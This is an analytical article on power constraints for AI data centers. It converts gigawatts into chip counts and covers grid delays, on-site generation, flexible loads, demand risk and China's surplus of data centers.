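Utilities plan in gigawatts, but AI companies care about how much computing each gigawatt can run. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, gives most of the figures needed for the conversion. In a server built around Nvidia's GB200, each chip accounts for 1,833 watts. Network and other computing equipment adds about 14%, and cooling and electrical losses add about another 14% on top of that, according to Epoch AI's model of a large data center. The total is about 2,380 watts per chip, so a 1 GW connection can run about 420,000 chips.

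Epoch AI compares chips by how many basic operations they can theoretically perform, measured in equivalents of the H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

| Chip | Power per chip, with all overhead | Chips per GW | Computing per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,660 watts | 600,000 | 0.6 million H100 equivalents |
| GB200 | 2,380 watts | 420,000 | 1.06 million H100 equivalents |

The newer GB300 draws slightly more power, so 1 GW runs about 396,000 of them. The 14% for network and other equipment could be from zero to 35%, which gives a range of 355,000 to 480,000 GB200 chips. Developers often quote the power of the computers without cooling. A "1 GW" data center quoted this way runs about 480,000 GB200 chips and needs a 1.14 GW connection.

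Data on OpenAI provide a check on the method. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, which is fewer per gigawatt than in the table because OpenAI also uses older chips. Dividing OpenAI's reported cloud spending by rental prices gives almost the same estimate, 1.6 million.

### What a year's delay costs

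Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at the same rate and every new data center opens a year late, the world will have 40% of the computing it would otherwise have had. If only a share *f* of the new capacity is a year late, available computing will be 1 − 0.6*f* times what companies had planned.

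| Share of new capacity delayed by a year | Computing available, compared with plan | Time behind plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | Less than 1 month |
| 25% | 85% | 2 months |
| 50% | 70% | 5 months |
| 100% | 40% | 12 months |

The table assumes the chips meant for a delayed site can't go anywhere else. But a large cloud company can often install them at another site, so the table gives an upper limit for delays in one region.

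How much a power shortage costs a data center's owner depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. In Epoch AI's model, a data center with 1 GW of computers costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. Electricity is only about $590 million of that, at 8.34 cents per kWh and 71% average use. Most of the rest is for the chips and the building, which the owner pays for whether or not the power is on.

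An owner that hasn't ordered its chips yet can buy newer ones when the power arrives. If a one-year delay allowed it to install GB200s instead of H100s, it would get 76% more computing from the same connection. About 16 months after opening, its total computing would match that of a site that had opened on time and kept its H100s. Few delays span a new generation of chips, though, and an AI company may care more about having computing before its rivals than about the total over several years. The computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a site that would have set the record if it had opened on time would have less than a third of the record capacity if it opened a year late.

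The leading AI companies can partly protect themselves from a power shortage by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing grew about 4.5-fold in 2025, much faster than the world total. But Epoch AI points out that the top companies may hold a much larger share within a few years, and their growth would then depend more on the pace of global construction. Until then, a power shortage would probably hurt smaller AI companies and academic researchers more, because they can't outbid the leaders.

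### Why projects are late

In March 2025, McGeady, Majkut and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that US developers could bring more than 80 GW of data centers online by 2030. They called the power sector's ability to serve this demand the biggest risk to the forecast. That autumn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview that the company's problem was "chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in." He blamed a shortage of finished buildings with power, so Microsoft may have been waiting for a utility, an electrician or a builder.

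Such statements are good evidence of a shortage at particular companies, but most chips don't seem to sit unused for very long. Epoch AI assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters from the sale of a chip to its first use. Its market overview, *AI chips*, described demand for chips in November 2026 as still greater than supply. If electricity were the only limit, unsold chips would be piling up.

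By late 2026, developers faced several other causes of delay. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, quotes an executive at the insurance firm Marsh who expects 50 to 60% of data center projects to miss the one- to two-year schedules developers are counting on. The estimate doesn't separate projects waiting for the grid from those held up by something else. One can tell them apart by asking whether a project could open on time if its utility offered full power tomorrow.

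A lack of power is often what delays AEP Ohio's new customers, who can't get it before late 2031. Equipment shortages are harder to classify as power shortages because they delay both the grid and the data centers. The consulting firm Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in 2025, and a new gas turbine takes five to seven years to get. Developers that build their own power plants instead of relying on a utility face the same wait for turbines.

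Other delays would remain even with unlimited power. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reports that shortages of skilled labor and local opposition threaten even high-profile projects backed by big technology companies. S&P Global describes the second quarter of 2025 as a turning point for the risk from opposition. In July 2026, New York's governor ordered the first statewide pause on new hyperscale data centers. If a utility builds a power line early and the town then refuses the project, the utility could be left with a line it doesn't need.

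Money seems to limit the leading companies less often. A case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* concluded in August 2026 that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on these companies' computing. However, Epoch AI had earlier calculated that spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on equipment and buildings would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. They will then depend more on lenders and investors, who can change their minds faster than a utility can cancel a power plant.

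Chip supply also limits how much computing a power delay can hold back. According to Patel, BloombergNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW. If developers filled every site with GB200s, that capacity would power about 53 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia had sold little more than 13 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, so many of the delayed sites would have waited for chips anyway.

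### Building a power plant on site

Because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost, an owner can pay far more for power to avoid waiting. If power from an on-site gas plant costs twice as much as grid power, the yearly cost of a data center with 1 GW of computers rises by about $590 million, or 7%. An owner who instead waits a year for the grid loses all of the data center's output for that year.

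*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates respiratory disease, rose sharply in nearby parts of Memphis.

An on-site power plant moves the risk of a wrong forecast from ratepayers to the data center's owner, who can bear it more easily. Suppose the owner spends $2.5 billion on 1.25 GW of generation, so that 1 GW can keep running when one unit breaks down. If the owner abandons the plant after five years and gets nothing for it, the loss is equal to about 6% of the $40 billion cost of a 1 GW data center. A household that pays for an idle plant through its electricity bill received none of the profits from the computing.

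The transfer of risk is incomplete if the data center keeps a grid connection as a backup, because the utility has to hold capacity for a customer that rarely buys power, and someone has to pay for that capacity. A utility can also be left with unused capacity if a customer it has already built for decides to generate its own power.

On-site power is unlikely to replace the grid for most data centers. The insurance broker Howden estimates that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid to keep their share of US grid capacity at about 5% through 2030. Arshad notes that Howden considers this unlikely. On-site plants also have to cope with sudden changes in demand that a large grid absorbs more easily. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of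 their rated capacity within a second. Gas turbines can't adjust that quickly, so a site without a grid connection also needs batteries or similar equipment.

Developers can also look for places with spare power, but S&P Global finds that surplus generating capacity is poorly matched to where companies plan to build. A disproportionate share of data centers are planned for the most constrained grids, such as PJM. Some projects are going abroad. Epoch AI expects a site for OpenAI in the United Arab Emirates to reach 2 million H100 equivalents in 2028, about eight times its expected size at the end of 2026. Power is only one reason to build there. A developer that moves a project abroad can leave an American utility with equipment it no longer needs, even if demand for AI has grown as forecast.

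### Data centers that give way at peak times

A grid has to meet demand in its busiest hour, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University asked how much new demand existing plants could serve if the new customers cut their use at the busiest times. They used hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 in 22 regional grids that cover about 95% of US peak load. They added a constant new load to each region and cut it back whenever total demand would have exceeded the region's past summer or winter peak. They then increased the new load until the cuts reached a chosen share of its yearly use.

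| Share of yearly use given up | New load the grids could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

In nearly 90% of the hours with a cut, the new customers could keep at least half of their load. For a data center, 0.25% of yearly use equals about 22 hours at full power. A data center delayed by one year loses as much computing as it would from 400 years of such cuts. If flexible customers could fit into existing capacity, utilities would avoid building about $150 billion of power plants, at $2 billion per gigawatt, and would avoid the risk of those plants being stranded.

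The 76 GW is an upper estimate for several reasons. The researchers compared demand with each region's past peaks and did not model the power lines within the region. The lines serving a cluster of data centers may be full even when the region has power to spare. Owners also take plants out of service for maintenance in spring and fall, so the capacity that met the summer peak isn't always available. The spare capacity can be used only once. If old plants close or ordinary demand grows, the same data centers will have to accept more cuts.

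Ostrovsky adds that if such cuts were easy, data centers would already be making them. The lost computing would cost only about $21 million a year at a site that costs $8.5 billion to own and run, so the average loss is probably not the obstacle. A landlord may have promised its tenant uninterrupted power. A company serving millions of users can't suspend service to all of them on a hot afternoon, so it may have to move the work to another region, which requires spare chips there.

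The first real cases are small compared with those in the study. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip AI cluster by 25% for three hours, mainly by slowing or pausing work that could wait. A 25% reduction would have covered an average hour of cuts in the study's 0.25% case, but not the worst hours. In August 2025, Google agreed with Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority to reduce some AI work when their grids were short of capacity.

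Grid operators are now making flexibility a condition of connection. Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires data centers of 75 MW and above that connect after 2025 to accept power cuts in a grid emergency, and FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of service for flexible customers. Data centers therefore bear more of the risk that a forecast is too low. They get power sooner, but if supply falls behind, they lose it before households do. The arrangement works only if the cuts happen, so a utility that skips building a plant needs direct control of the load or a penalty large enough to matter to a customer with billions of dollars of chips.

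### Would higher prices slow AI?

A shortage also raises the price of power, but this should have little effect on AI. *AI for AI* models an extreme case in Texas, in which data center demand grows by 6 GW a year and nobody builds new supply. The average wholesale price doubles over ten years, from 3 to 6 cents per kWh. For a data center with 1 GW of computers, the extra 3 cents adds about $210 million a year, or 2.5% of its total cost. In the model, other customers cut back much more than data centers do. High prices mostly push out factories and strain household budgets, and AI companies lose computing mainly when they can't get a power connection at all.

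### How demand could fall short

The planned data centers need a great deal of revenue from AI computing to justify them. If all 90 GW of growth in the utilities' forecasts were AI data centers, they would cost about $670 billion a year to own and run, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate. Epoch AI cites reports that Anthropic took in $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing. But its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, by Ostrovsky's figures, far faster than its computing costs. At that pace, revenue would exceed its 2025 computing bill within months. The risk is that growth slows after companies have committed to the next round of construction.

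The risk also varies within the industry. Wang and Chen conclude that speculative data center projects look like a bubble, while the largest infrastructure companies have real revenue and high profit margins. They cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related investment will grow from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, which implies growth of about 16% a year. Computing has recently grown much faster than that, so under the bank's baseline it can keep its recent pace only if each dollar buys more computing.

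Equipment could also sit idle if a few AI companies win most of the customers, because the data centers built for the others would need new tenants. So far, tenants have been easy to find. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, an xAI competitor, as the user of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center where xAI trained Grok 4. The facility did not stand idle for long between users, but nearly every AI company wanted more computing at the time.

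### Efficiency and extra use

More efficient chips and models could reduce power demand even if AI does well. At the largest data centers, computing capacity has doubled every seven months and power capacity every ten. Computing has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so each watt supports about 43% more computing every year. OpenAI's figures for 2025 are similar, with computing up 4.5-fold and power up 3.2-fold. Part of this gain came from the switch to the GB200 generation and may not be repeated every year.

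Cheaper computing encourages more use. If the energy for each task falls by half and people run 2.5 times as many tasks, total energy use rises by 25%. Economists call this a rebound. In 2026 the extra use clearly exceeded the savings. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while basic computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better memory and faster links between chips explain the difference. Companies could have met a 2.6-fold rise in demand for agent work with hardly any growth in their fleets beyond ordinary efficiency gains, but the total computing power of Google's AI chip shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

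This doesn't prove that lower prices caused the growth. Models also became more capable, and ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 50 million in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Both changes would have raised energy use even if prices hadn't fallen. Chip sales reflect what buyers expect to need, and if buyers overestimate, some of those chips will sit idle.

The balance between power supply and demand could change without a slump in AI. If each watt keeps supporting 43% more computing every year, AI's power use rises only when its computing grows by more than 43% a year. AI computing now grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. If that slowed to 1.43, AI companies would still be expanding quickly, but their power demand would stop rising. A utility with plants due in 2030 could then have a surplus even if the AI industry was reporting record sales.

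### After the November 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports. In a national survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centers in their area. Concern about electricity bills is one reason. Cornell researchers estimated that data centers on four grids paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in 2025 infrastructure costs tied to their growth.

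*Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the energy analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned data center capacity faces new risk after the elections, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The lost demand would be smaller than that. For example, if developers would otherwise have built a quarter of that capacity, and opposition stops half of those projects, the loss is about 24 GW, some of which would move to places with less opposition.

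Even a much smaller loss could hurt a utility that has already started building. Georgia's commission approved nearly 10 GW of capacity in 2025, and political opposition can come after such an approval. A data center with a signed contract would still owe its minimum bill if a county refused it permission to build, unless the contract excused it. But a utility that built for projects without signed contracts could charge only its other customers if those projects were blocked.

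Vistra, a large competitive power company with plants in Texas and PJM, reacted calmly to the midterm results. Its chief executive, Jim Burke, said on a November 6 call that queues "were overstated across the country and especially in ERCOT" because developers were speculating (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Burke had supported the Texas data center pause in August, saying "I'd like to see the queues culled" (DiGangi, 2026, *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say*). Executives at Sempra, whose Texas utility Oncor had a pipeline of nearly 300 GW, also backed the pause and wanted a lasting solution as public opposition grew (Penrod, 2026, *Oncor weighs impact of Texas data center freeze*).

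Vistra could gain from lower forecasts, which discourage rivals from building plants that would reduce its prices, but investors value the company partly for expected growth from data centers. Its view has been consistent. In May, Utility Dive reported that Burke thought annual growth of at least 5 to 6% through 2030 was reasonable in Texas, and 2 to 3% in PJM. If the Texas peak grows 5 to 6% a year from its 2026 record of 91 GW, it will reach 111 to 115 GW in 2030. That increase of 20 to 24 GW is much less than the 65 GW of projects that looked eligible for the firmest group in Batch Zero, but it would still be the fastest growth Texas has seen in decades.

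### What a surplus would do to AI

If utilities build too much, power becomes cheap and grid connections become easy to get. Cheap power would help AI companies only a little, because halving the price of electricity would lower the yearly cost of a data center with 1 GW of computers by about 3.5%. Existing grid connections and empty buildings are worth more, because they could save a new owner years of waiting. An AI company that recovered quickly from a slump, or a university that could never have afforded to build a powered site, might get one for much less than it cost to build.

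Losses would also make investors more cautious. On a $40 billion data center, each percentage point increase in the cost of capital adds about $400 million in the first year, so an increase of 1.5 points would cost as much as the entire electricity bill. A power surplus could therefore slow new computing if it frightened lenders, even if the power were free. This would affect the largest technology companies least, because they have other profitable businesses, and would immediately affect neoclouds that borrow against their chips.

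The chips would lose value fast, unlike the fiber left over from the dot-com boom. Two idle years use up 40% of the life of a chip that lasts five years, but only 7% of the life of a cable that lasts 30. Most of the loss would fall on nearly new equipment, because if capacity has been growing 2.5-fold a year, about 84% of it is less than two years old when a slump begins.

A bankrupt company's chips would probably keep running. An H100 uses about 10 cents' worth of electricity an hour, including cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 an hour for equivalent computing in 2024. That price could fall by about 95% and still cover the electricity, though owners also have to pay for staff and repairs. Someone would likely buy the chips cheaply and rent them out for very little. Researchers and startups would benefit for a few years, much as internet companies benefited from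 cheap fiber, while the original investors would take the loss.

Spare electricity would also keep old chips useful for longer, because owners could add new chips without retiring the old ones. When power connections are scarce, an owner with 1 GW of H100s has a strong reason to replace them with GB200s and get 76% more computing from the same power.

Data center buildings are harder to reuse than they look, because one designed for today's machines may lack the cooling and wiring for later ones. The IEA expects that a refrigerator-sized space in an AI data center will soon draw as much power as 65 households at peak demand. Heatmap points to a related problem for landlords, whose tenants may have to buy several generations of chips during one lease. A tenant that can't afford the next generation may leave with years of rent unpaid.

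Grid connections last much longer, but they can be used only where they are built. Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise told Utility Dive that an abandoned project could leave up to a gigawatt of connection capacity unused and that "we don't really have anything else that could take up that space." Arun expects utilities to keep their planned solar and batteries even in a slump, because they are cheaper and would still be useful if growth slowed. Data centers that fail to get power today can't stand empty after a crash, and Arun sees the slow growth of the power sector as the ultimate limit on how large an AI bubble can become.

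### China's empty data centers

China has had a surplus of AI data centers. Local governments and companies, many with no experience in computing, announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese news outlets, reported that up to 80% of the new computing capacity was unused. The monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000. In July 2025, Reuters reported that many sites were running at 20 to 30% of capacity and that the government was planning a national network to sell the surplus.

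Cheap power had helped cause the problem, because planners had encouraged data centers in western provinces with plenty of electricity and land, far from the coastal cities where most customers are. Distance matters little when a company trains a model over several months, but it slows the answers when people use one. Many operators had prepared for training just as demand shifted toward everyday use, and some had bought a mixture of chips that didn't work well together.

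The national network was meant to overcome distance by sending suitable work to remote sites. It could do less about chip quality, which US export controls also limit. By late 2026, the shortage of advanced chips looked like the more serious constraint. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including chips it makes itself, while the United States has received 72%. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in power-rich Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Some of the older sites may have filled since 2025, but spare electricity has not let China catch up in computing. American companies can buy the newest chips, so they could make much better use of a power surplus if it was near a site where they could build.
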